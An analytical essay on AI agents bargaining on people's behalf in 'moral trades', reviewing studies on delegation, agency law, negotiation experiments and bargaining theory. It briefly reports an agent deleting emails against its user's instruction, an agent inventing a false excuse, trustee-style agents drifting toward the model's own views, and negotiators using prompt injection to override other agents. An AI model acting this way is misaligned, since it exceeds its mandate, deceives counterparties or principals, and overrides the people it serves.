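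The researchers tested their method with data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms in people's place. The final statements were clearly worse for the people replaced when the models were untrained, but about as good when the models were trained, even if a model replaced everyone in the group.

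This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model estimated how much people would agree with each statement and nobody asked them. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so a poor stand-in for one person could do little damage. In one example, a participant worried that a severe tax would drive wealthy people abroad, but the smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and thought it captured the nuances. A bargaining agent that did this would concede her main concern. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations and don't recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

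In their main experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked 746 participants to rate three ways of setting a budget for AI safety: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most liked taking part best. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. These ratings don't measure whether the agents were accurate, and Fell's study shows that people's ratings of an agent can differ greatly from its accuracy.

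In a separate experiment with simulated people, the same researchers found that an agent moved the final budget closer to its principal's wishes when the principal told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the principal's preferences as numbers also helped, and exaggerating them helped less than stating them plainly. Results also depended on which language model the agent used. Two people whose agents model their values equally accurately could therefore get quite different results.

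### Why faithful agents aren't enough

Game theorists call this a delegation game, in which several principals each send an agent and the agents' choices determine what happens to everyone. Ana and Ben's two policies show how such a game can go wrong. A "reversed" value model in the table mixes up which policy its principal cares about more.

| Ana's value model | Ben's value model | What the agents do | Ana's score | Ben's score |
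| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | Agree on a swap | 8 | 8 |
| Correct | Correct | Fail to agree, so a coin decides each policy | 5 | 5 |
| Reversed | Correct | See no possible gain, so a coin decides each policy | 5 | 5 |
| Reversed | Reversed | Agree on the wrong swap | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, Ben loses 3 points because Ana's agent has misunderstood her, even though his own agent does nothing wrong. In the last row, the agents cooperate perfectly, but their principals would have done better with no deal.

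Theorists have proved a general version of this. The gap between the principals' total welfare and the best total they could have had is at most the sum of three terms. These measure how badly the agents cooperate, how far each agent's preferences are from its principal's, and how far the agents' weighting of the parties is from the weighting used to judge the outcome. The principals might get the best result by luck, but only reducing all three terms to zero guarantees it. The third term matters because faithful, cooperative agents can reach a Pareto optimal deal that still gives one side nearly all the gain.

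These terms are hard to quantify in practice because every possible outcome needs a score on a common scale. The proof also assumes that only the agents act. But Paul has to give up the meat himself, so a deal based on a misjudgment of him may fail.

### The mandate

An agent's model of its principal's values will contain errors, so it matters a lot what the agent may do without asking. At the outset, Fell's participants all preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as they came to trust it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They would require the user's consent for certain high-stakes actions and in sensitive fields such as finance.

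In a moral trade, whether an agent asks its principal before making a concession should probably depend on how hard the concession is to undo and how well the agent knows the principal's views. Victoria's agent might redirect $50 of her donations without asking, but it should ask before it promises a year of her behaviour, or if an offer comes close to something she has said she would refuse.

Under agency law, an agent's actual authority covers what it reasonably believes its principal has consented to, including things she never spelled out (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). If a manager tells her assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, he probably has the authority to pay $150 for a courier, even if the post would have cost $75. The more discretion she gives him, the more often she has to accept reasonable choices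 that she regrets.

This test handles Victoria's beef-and-chicken deal better than her literal instructions do. Her agent knew that she wanted fewer animals to suffer, so it could hardly have believed that she would pay a man to eat more of them. Other cases would be much less clear, because a year without meat has no going rate as a courier does. A court would struggle to decide what a reasonable agent should have paid for it.

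The law of agency also doesn't apply to software directly. Desai and Riedl treat it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly by restricting the interfaces an agent uses to reach other services. A donation account could have a hard limit of 1 percent of Victoria's income, whatever her agent had promised. A written instruction is weaker protection than a spending limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta who reported that her agent deleted emails without her approval, though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait. But even a spending limit can't stop an agent from promising something its principal finds repugnant.

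### The provider's interests

Victoria's agent also comes from a company. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon, whose shopping agent can buy from competing websites for customers. Amazon has reasons to favour its own products and its advertisers, and it doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs them against the alternatives. A provider of moral trades could similarly steer donors towards a partner charity, and Victoria would never see the offers her agent passed over.

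Companies may be tempted to misuse the value model, because it records the least the user would accept for each concession. The brief would let companies use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. It would also require companies to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and forbid steering that materially harms the user.

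They want these duties to fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. They call for legislation because courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on those companies under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. Their proposal would start with healthcare and finance, so a service that arranged moral trades might fall outside it for years. The proposal also deals mainly with commercial conflicts of interest, but a model can have moral leanings that no company pays for.

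### Stated convictions and predicted ones

Suppose Paul's agent has read everything he has written and predicts that he would come to care about animals after a few months' thought. It could bargain for Paul as he is or as it expects him to become. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this choice with an old argument about politicians. A delegate votes as the voters would, while a trustee uses his own judgement about what is best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for AI. He thought it might follow our "extrapolated volition", meaning what we would want if we knew more and had longer to think.

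An agent might rely on predicted convictions because stated ones are often half-formed or rest on mistakes, and because a long deal may bind someone whose convictions have since changed. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their policy views more when they joined the discussion than when they sent an agent. Someone who delegates may therefore miss the deliberation that would have changed her instructions, and a thoughtful agent could try to make up for that.

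The argument against relying on a model's prediction is that nobody can check it, and the model's own opinions may influence it. Fulay and colleagues generated 100 fictional American voters and had language models vote for them on contested policies. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how each policy would affect the voter in the short and long term. When the trustees weighted long-term effects heavily, their votes moved towards the position the model took when it represented no voter. Agreement with that position rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles shifted most.

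The voters were fictional, the models are old, and a person's long-term interests aren't the same as her considered moral views. But moral views would be even harder to check, so they probably leave at least as much room for the model's own opinions.

Acting on predicted convictions also causes a problem specific to trade. If Paul's agent acts on a prediction that he will come to care about animals, it should have him give up meat without asking for anything in return, and the fight against poverty loses Victoria's 1 percent. If many agents run on similar models and all predict that their principals will end up with similar views, the disagreements that make moral trade possible will start to disappear from the bargaining, even though nobody has changed their mind.

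An agent can still correct its principal's factual mistakes without changing her values. The trustees in the experiment did better on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccines and carbon emissions. Victoria would certainly want to know that switching from beef to chicken kills more animals. On questions of value, it is safer to trade on what she says she believes. If her agent expects her to change her mind, it can tell her so and look for short deals that she is free to leave.

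## Finding a partner and settling the terms

Once Victoria's agent knows what she would give up, it has to find somebody like Paul. Legislators need little help finding partners because they know one another's positions and meet constantly. A senator with one overriding cause can easily tell who wants her vote on other bills. Ord thinks such exchanges let legislators pass combinations of policies that both sides prefer. Ordinary voters also have something to swap, but before the internet they had hardly any way to find a partner.

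In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair introduced voters to partners in other states. Suppose that in 2000 a man in a swing state prefers Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush, while a woman in a safe state prefers Gore to Nader and Nader to Bush. If they both vote for their favourites, her vote for Gore can hardly affect the result. If they swap, Gore gains a vote in the swing state. Nader still gets one vote, and it helps him as much as before, because he is trying to win 5 percent of the national vote to qualify for federal funding at the next election.

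The vote-swapping sites were simple markets where people posted offers and looked for a match. Ord puts the number of users in the thousands, while about 100 million Americans voted in 2000. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects vote swapping "when conducted honestly and without money changing hands". That wording doesn't cover swaps where one voter pays the other, which is the easiest way to even up an unequal swap.

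Repledge, the site that planned to cancel out donations to opposing parties in 2012, also faced a problem with election law. Its users would have paid in their money and named a party and a charity. If Republicans had put in $500,000 and Democrats $400,000, charities would have received $400,000 from each side, and the Republican Party would have received the remaining $100,000. The founder, Eric Zolt, asked the Federal Election Commission how its rules on contributions applied. The commissioners split 3–3, so he got no clear answer, and the site closed.

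Votes and dollars are fairly easy to match because one vote or dollar is much like another. Victoria is offering to donate 1 percent of her income if someone else goes vegetarian for a year, so she needs a partner like Paul. Ord calls simple exchanges like hers moral barter, which works only when each side happens to have what the other wants. With the special currency he imagines, Victoria could earn credit by giving to a charity that one stranger cares about and spend it on another stranger's vegetarianism.

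### An order book for opposed donations

Rebecca and Christopher planned to give $1,000 each, and they could cancel their donations dollar for dollar. Ord also describes how a site could match donors who think one campaign uses money better than the other. Each donor enters the most she would give and a rate, such as "cancel each dollar against 0.8 dollars" pledged to the other side. The site matches compatible offers automatically, as a stock exchange does.

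Suppose Rebecca pledges $6,000 to gun rights at a rate of 0.8, meaning she will give up a dollar if the gun-control campaign loses at least 80 cents. Christopher pledges $4,250 to gun control at a rate of 1.1, so he wants gun rights to lose at least $1.10 for each dollar he gives up. The site can satisfy both by canceling 85 cents of his money against each dollar of hers, since each dollar he gives up then removes about $1.18 of hers. It cancels his whole pledge against $5,000 of hers and sends the combined $9,250 to Oxfam. Her remaining $1,000 goes to gun rights.

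Two offers are compatible if their rates multiply to 1 or less. Here the product is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. If Christopher had asked for 1.5, the product would be 1.2 and the offers would not match, because the two donors' combined confidence that their own side's dollars do more would be too high.

Both donors would have accepted any rate between 80 and about 91 cents. The site needs a rule for choosing one, and each donor has a reason to claim she needs a better rate than she does. Ord expects the hardest bargainers to go unmatched, along with some donors on the more popular side. He would begin with one-for-one exchanges to keep the first attempt simple.

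An AI agent could work out Rebecca's rate from what she believes about the two campaigns. It would be more useful for offers that don't fit an order book, such as one from a man who will give up chicken and pork but not his mother's Sunday roast beef.

### Why bargaining might become almost free

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle conflicts over things like pollution through private deals if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, they have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, and the costs of doing this, called transaction costs, often exceed what the deal is worth. Krier thinks AI agents could nearly eliminate these costs. An agent doesn't get tired, it could describe its principal's wishes to millions of other agents, and it might do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees.

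If he is right, the saving matters a great deal for moral trade, because individual deals are small. Victoria's 1 percent comes to several hundred dollars a year. If she had to pay a broker that much to find Paul, she would do better to give the money away instead.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a similar case. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can open negotiations early, run many at once and hold out for longer than a person would. Agents also make it worthwhile to try some things that nobody would have bothered with before. They could make better matching methods practical too, such as the deferred acceptance algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

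Suppose Victoria and another vegetarian, Walter, are each looking for a meat-eater to trade with. Paul eats meat most days and Petra only at weekends, so both vegetarians apply to Paul first. He prefers Victoria's offer, keeps it for the time being, and turns Walter down. Walter then applies to Petra, who has no better offer, and the process stops. The result is stable, meaning that no vegetarian and meat-eater would both prefer each other to their current partners. The side that applies also has no reason to misstate its preferences.

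With thousands of people on each side, Victoria would have to rank thousands of strangers, which is one reason most matching sites use a cruder method. Her agent could produce the ranking from its value model. But this version of the algorithm assumes the terms of each match are already set, and Victoria and Paul still have to agree on how much she gives and what he stops eating.

### Congestion and lost signals

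Shahidi and colleagues don't assume that easier bargaining makes a market work better. When AI makes tailored cover letters easy to write, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Paul could face the same problem. His agent could read 10,000 offers overnight, but he can consider only a few himself. If he wants to approve any promise about what he eats, as the people in Fell's study of household energy would probably insist on doing, his agent has to cut the offers to perhaps three, so it makes most of the decision before he sees any of them.

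A reader commenting on Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows what people really want or can do. If Victoria spends an evening talking to Paul about factory farming, he learns that she means it, but he learns very little from a heartfelt message that her agent has sent to every meat-eater in the country. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some of the barriers that agents remove, for instance by charging for each post.

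A charge would reduce the number of idle offers, but I doubt it would measure sincerity as well as effort does, because $5 matters much less to a rich donor than to a student who feels just as strongly. Giving up an evening is at least a little closer to an equal sacrifice for both.

It is also hard for an agent to know what to search for. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in describing such complicated preferences can add up. They expect people to adopt agents first where preferences are simple. Victoria's preferences are more like the buyer's, so good agents for moral trade will probably arrive later than good agents for selling furniture.

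### Agents in a real market

So far, agents have mostly traded furniture and similar goods. The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for 69 of the AI company's employees. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent with $100 to spend then traded on each person's behalf on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

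The participants seemed happy with this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side, and the average was close to 4. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes the model, so other people might be less keen.

The agents' mistakes were mostly harmless. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him a snowboard he already owned and didn't need another of. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by claiming that it had been busy moving house. A false detail like that would matter more in a moral trade, because Paul's decision depends on what Victoria's agent tells him about her convictions, and the agent could make those up too.

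### Warm and cold bargainers

An agent's manner affects whether it gets a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy towards the other side.

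Warm agents reached agreement more often than colder agents but got less for themselves when they did. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made. In the lease and job negotiations, where several issues were open and both sides could gain, warm agents still earned more points overall because they closed more deals.

This suggests that Victoria should want a warm agent. Such an agent might settle on 1.2 percent of her income when a tougher one would have got Paul to agree to 1 percent, but then she loses only a little money. If the talks fail, Paul goes on eating meat and the poverty charities get nothing extra, so she and Paul both lose nearly everything they had hoped for.

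Some entrants also used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other side's model will follow as an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such methods had effects that the theory of human negotiation doesn't fully explain. Limits on what Victoria's agent may concede do little good if a stranger's message can override them. The agents in the competition all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, and current models may be less vulnerable to such messages.

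### Trading chips

Two other experiments used a game with coloured chips that works rather like Ana and Ben's two policies. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates 70 cents for them to share. The researchers know all the values, so they can calculate the largest total gain a group could make and see how close the group came.

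*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people who played a bargaining game against one another with language models that played separate games from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gain and the best language-model agents 62 percent. A program written for the game, which inferred the other players' values from the offers they accepted and refused, achieved up to 80 percent across the versions.

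People and models got similar results in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which seems fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player. The same habit could prevent a moral trade. Rebecca and Christopher might both refuse to cancel a dollar against 85 cents, even though each would be satisfied with the result.

The models were too generous. They often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. They also committed their chips early and then had too few left for a better trade. Such an agent would promise Victoria's 1 percent to the first willing stranger and have nothing left to offer when Paul turned up. These were 2024 models with simple instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but agents will still be tempted to take the first acceptable offer as long as they don't know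 what the next one will be.

*Choose Your Agent* tested three kinds of AI help with 243 people playing the same game, again in groups of three. An adviser suggested each move, a coach commented on the move a player had in mind, and a delegate made the player's moves without asking. Everyone played one game with each kind of help and could ignore it on any turn. Earlier groups without AI had made about 54 percent of the possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The delegate's improvement is only suggestive, because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested.

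When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of the players chose the adviser and 19 percent chose the delegate. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious swaps. They also had little time, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took about 10 seconds to answer.

When Victoria rejects a proposal that her agent rates highly, she may be correcting its picture of what she cares about, so the results with chips don't show that she should let a delegate decide for her. Unlike her values, the chips' values are printed on the screen, and a player who overrides good advice just loses money.

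### A go-between who improves the deal

In a December 2026 study, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one condition, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1, a language model, interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

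Bringing in the go-between after a first deal is meant to make people more open. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide her deadline while they negotiate the price, because the seller could use it to charge more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely reveal the deadline, and she may find that he wants to finish quickly too. If the go-between's proposal is no better, she still has the first deal.

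Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People who had the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others. Only the people with the go-between were interviewed, so some of that difference may come from the attention they received. Yang and Nyarko also didn't measure what the extra terms were worth, so acceptance is the only evidence that both sides gained.

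I think this arrangement suits moral trade better than full delegation does. Suppose Victoria has agreed to give 1 percent of her income in exchange for Paul going a year without meat. Paul then tells the go-between that he will badly miss roast beef on Sundays, and Victoria tells it that she worries most about hens in cages. The go-between could propose that Paul keep the roast and give up eggs. They might not have raised these concerns while they were still negotiating the 1 percent, for fear of looking ready to give way. Both can read the new terms before they agree.

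### Stronger and weaker agents

The go-between works for both sides, but when each side brings its own agent, one agent may be better than the other. Anthropic tested this by running its office market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of those runs, each participant's agent was equally likely to be Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Opus 4.5, then its best.

For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when the seller had the weaker model and $65 when the seller had the stronger one.

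The participants didn't seem to notice. When they saw the results, they rated each model's deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred what the stronger model got them and 11 preferred what the weaker one did, a split that could easily be chance.

A disadvantage like this would be even harder to spot in a moral trade. Anyone who suspects that $38 was too little for a bike can look up what similar bikes sell for. But if Paul's agent gets Victoria to give 2 percent when Paul would have settled for 1, she has nothing to compare it with and may keep thinking she got a bargain.

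She probably couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough, either. In the office market, people who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell more or pay less. They did sell at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices to begin with.

Krier expects inequality between agents to fade as the technology gets cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He suggests that until then, governments or philanthropists could pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them, as the state does with public defenders. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure. Copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep prices down, but an agent's price could rise with the stakes if more computing power helps it bargain better. They expect the benefit of extra computing to shrink eventually.

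Krier may well be right about trades the size of Victoria and Paul's, because hardly anyone would spend $200 on computing to save $50. But two large foundations bargaining over $100 million would have a strong reason to outspend each other on computing.

People can then end up competing through their choice of agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two parties bargaining over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it claim a larger share. If both use expensive models without the tool, the first party gets 3.91 and the second gets 4.23. But whatever the other does, the first party does better with the cheap model, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each.

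If the tool is banned, both parties still choose cheap models, and they get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off than before and would have a reason to oppose the ban. The researchers made up these numbers to show what could happen, but a service for moral trade would face the same problem when deciding which models and tools its users could bring.

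### Bargaining over values

In all these experiments, people and agents traded goods, money or points. Nobody objects on principle to giving up a blue chip or feels ashamed of selling a bike for too little. The results show that agents can find partners and agree on terms when they know what each thing is worth to their principals, but not whether an agent would recognise an offer that its principal would be ashamed to accept.

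The experiments on AI safety budgets by Anthis and colleagues come closer, because the agents argued over political priorities. But each real participant shared the discussion with four simulated people, so no two real people's agents bargained with each other. The agents were also dividing a single budget, so nobody could offer to eat less meat in return for more spending on privacy. Victoria and Paul's trade depends on that kind of exchange across unrelated issues.

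In a larger experiment with only simulated people, the researchers measured how closely the final budget matched what each person had wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities and subtracted half the total from 100. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and got 25 percent for each would score 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 got their principals closer to what they wanted than agents on any of the other four models did, and those on Mistral Large did worst. Agents that spoke later also did better, which is a little disturbing because speaking order has nothing to do with what anyone values. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or personal stories made no significant difference.

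*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains agents to reach agreement despite opposed values. It uses 25 pairs of invented characters, including one who cares most about speed and one who wants people to do everything without technology. Another model judges whether the two agents have agreed on a single concrete plan. A pair could pass this check even if one agent gave up everything its principal cares about, so the check doesn't distinguish a good compromise from a surrender. To test for moral trade, researchers would have to ask both principals whether they preferred the deal to the default.

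### When every agent runs on the same model

Victoria and Paul may well use agents built on the same model, as both sides did in most of these experiments. The two agents would then tend to make the same mistakes. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with opposed political positions drifted towards their model's leanings as they debated. If the model leaned towards vegetarianism, Paul's agent might agree to give up meat for too little in return, and Victoria's agent would see nothing odd in the terms. Other work they cite found that groups of interacting agents can develop biases that no agent shows alone.

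Shared refusals could also prevent some trades. Anthis and colleagues had to drop 53 of the 6,000 discussions they started, less than 1 percent, because models refused to talk about biological research. There may be good reasons for such refusals. But if every agent refused the same subject, people with strong views on it would find nobody to trade with, even if many partners were willing. A message that tricked one agent into conceding would also probably work on all the others.

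Using a variety of models would reduce these risks, but some agents would again be stronger than others. When Anthis and colleagues repeated their budget experiment with five models from Google's Gemini family, the models differed less in influence than models from different companies had. A service could offer several models from different companies that bargain about equally well. Somebody would have to keep testing them, however, because a new release could suddenly give one side an advantage, and the office market suggests that the people on the losing side wouldn't complain.

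## Hidden preferences and concessions that would have happened anyway

Two equally good agents can still miss a deal that both their principals want, because each may gain by misleading the other. Suppose Paul would give up meat for a year if Victoria gave an extra $300 to the poor, and Victoria would give up to $500. Any sum in between is better for both than no deal, but neither agent knows the other side's limit. If Paul's agent says he needs at least $450 and Victoria's agent believes it, the poor get $150 more than Paul would have settled for. But if Victoria's agent has insisted that she can't go above $350, the talks break down.

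People who exaggerate in an ordinary sale usually do it for themselves. Paul's agent would be exaggerating to help people in poor countries, so Paul might not feel guilty. Ord points out that some moral views make their holders better trading partners, since others can believe a person who thinks lying is always wrong. But that person's agent would also have to be unwilling to lie, and the other side would need some way to know this.

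### What hidden values cost

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can fully eliminate this problem. They consider a seller with a single object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some range. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not benefit both. Each party values every extra dollar as much as the last, so neither minds risk.

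Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of these requirements: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, honesty is each side's best policy when the other is honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. Here Paul is the seller, the object is his year without meat, and the price is Victoria's donation. Paul doesn't have to receive the money himself, as long as he cares equally about each donated dollar.

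The theorem covers every way of haggling, because any of them can be replaced by a broker who produces the same outcome. Each side privately reports its value to the broker, who works out how each would have haggled with that value and carries out the result. If Paul could gain by lying to the broker, he could also have gained by haggling differently. So if both sides were already haggling as well as they could, neither gains by lying. The proof therefore only has to show that no broker can arrange every worthwhile trade while giving both sides reason to be honest, and this limit applies however fast or clever the negotiators are.

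In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or $0 and $1,000. If Victoria and Paul traded whenever she valued his year more than he did, the gain would average 1/6, or about $167, counting the cases with no deal as zero. A broker could get them to report their limits honestly by charging Victoria only Paul's limit and paying Paul all of Victoria's. Her report would affect whether they trade but not what she pays, so she would have no reason to understate her limit. Likewise, Paul would have no reason to overstate his. But the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that each side then receives the entire gain. The trade produces that gain only once, so somebody has to supply the other $167, on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

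Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is

the integral of d × (1 − d) from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64

That is about $141, or 84 percent of the possible $167. The scheme loses 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but they are the smallest ones.

In one simple game that does this well, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, if Paul would sell for as little as $400, he asks for $517, and if Victoria would pay up to $600, she offers $483. They don't trade, although a trade would have given them $200 to share.

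A broker that wants to make as much money as possible would allow a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. The average gain then falls to about $83, and the broker keeps half of it. A company that ran the only market for moral trades would therefore have a reason to block many trades that would benefit both sides.

The 84 percent also depends on the values being evenly spread. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best unsubsidised scheme captures at least half of the possible gain however the values are spread, but barely more than half in the worst cases.

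### Does repeated dealing help?

Forethought concedes that theorems like this one apply to its proposed neutral mediator. It hopes for a design in which lying is seldom worthwhile, or in which people can't easily tell when it is. A commenter replied that if no rules can beat the theoretical limit, one might as well choose rules that make honesty the best strategy and accept the lost deals. The commenter also suggested making each bargain part of a bigger game that keeps what people reveal for use in later negotiations, much as lenders keep credit scores. The theorem would still apply to the bigger game, but the overall loss might be smaller.

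Forethought said it would also look to reputation, repeated dealing, and bringing in more parties and issues, though it had no theorem to cite. It added that real bargainers don't calculate perfectly, which might leave room for honesty. That hope seems weak for AI agents, which would presumably calculate better than the people they serve.

In *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, Athey and Miller (2007) study two people who trade repeatedly and whose valuations change at random from one period to the next. They prove that every worthwhile trade can go through if the traders care at least half as much about the next period as about this one, and if payments only have to balance on average. If payments must balance exactly in every period, some worthwhile trades will not happen.

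When values change over time, a buyer who is keen today doesn't know how keen she will be next time, so the prospect of future deals can give her a reason to be honest now. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, show that efficient trade gets harder as values become more persistent. If values never change, the original impossibility result still holds no matter how often the two sides deal. Meeting more frequently may not help, because values have less time to change between meetings.

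This is bad news for moral trade, because people's convictions tend to change slowly. Victoria's concern for animals will probably be much the same next year. Paul's circumstances may vary more, since going without meat is harder in a year when he travels a lot. Repeated dealing could help with hidden difficulties of that kind. In *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, Lamba (2022) also finds that efficiency fails when values are very persistent. He adds that if the traders can pick up hints about each other's values, an intermediary that pays out in bad periods and collects in good ones does better than direct payments.

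Adding issues to a negotiation helps only if the parties value them in the right way in combination. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) considers two parties who each own one of two different assets. Suppose a conservationist and a farmer own neighbouring plots, and she wants an unbroken reserve while he wants one big field. Each values the two plots together at more than the sum of their separate values. Fully efficient trade is sometimes possible in such cases, but never when a second plot is worth less to someone who already has one.

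Adding buyers and sellers is more promising, because the loss per person shrinks towards zero as their numbers grow, according to the same textbook chapter. If thousands of people are willing to give up meat for a year in exchange for money, Paul's agent can't hold out for $450, because someone else will accept $320. This doesn't help the conservationist and the farmer, since nobody else owns those plots.

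Forethought also mentioned a claim that the losses are small in practice. The commenter had skimmed the paper behind it and objected that it allowed only a few possible values on each side. An example from Myerson and Satterthwaite shows why this restriction matters a good deal. The object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. If there is even a small chance of any value in between, no procedure can do so.

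Scruples might also help. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models traders who partly ask themselves how they would do if the other side adopted their own strategy. When every trade is worthwhile, even a slight concern of this kind eliminates failed deals, whereas ordinary altruism has to be fairly strong to do the same. A developer could try to build agents that bargain this way. But the result doesn't overturn the theorem, because in the version of the model where the buyer's value is hidden, the seller's cost is known and selfish traders can already reach the efficient outcome.

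### Would Paul have changed anyway?

Suppose now that Victoria and Paul have been completely honest about their limits and have settled on $300. His year without meat is worth $500 to her, so she seems to gain $200. But she gains nothing from his diet if he was about to change it anyway. If p is the chance that he was, her expected gain is

(1 − p) × $500 − $300

If there is a 20 percent chance that Paul would have made his concession anyway, Victoria expects to gain $100 from the deal. At 40 percent she expects to gain nothing, and above that she would do better to keep her money. If Paul's agent had bargained her up to $450, she would expect to lose from the deal at any chance above 10 percent. The more she pays, the more confident she needs to be that Paul wouldn't have made the concession anyway. Paul has the same worry about Victoria, who might have been about to give more to the poor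 without a deal.

This is the problem of counterfactual trust. Ord thinks contract law can't solve it, although the law can help when somebody breaks a promise. Shoppers rarely face the problem, because the greengrocer wasn't going to give them the vegetables for free, but donors do. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post responding to Ord's early work on moral trade, points out that a charity that claims to save a life for a certain sum is making a claim about what would happen without the gift. Another donor might have paid instead. Charity evaluators can partly deal with this by checking how much more money a charity could use, but nobody checks what Paul would have eaten without the trade.

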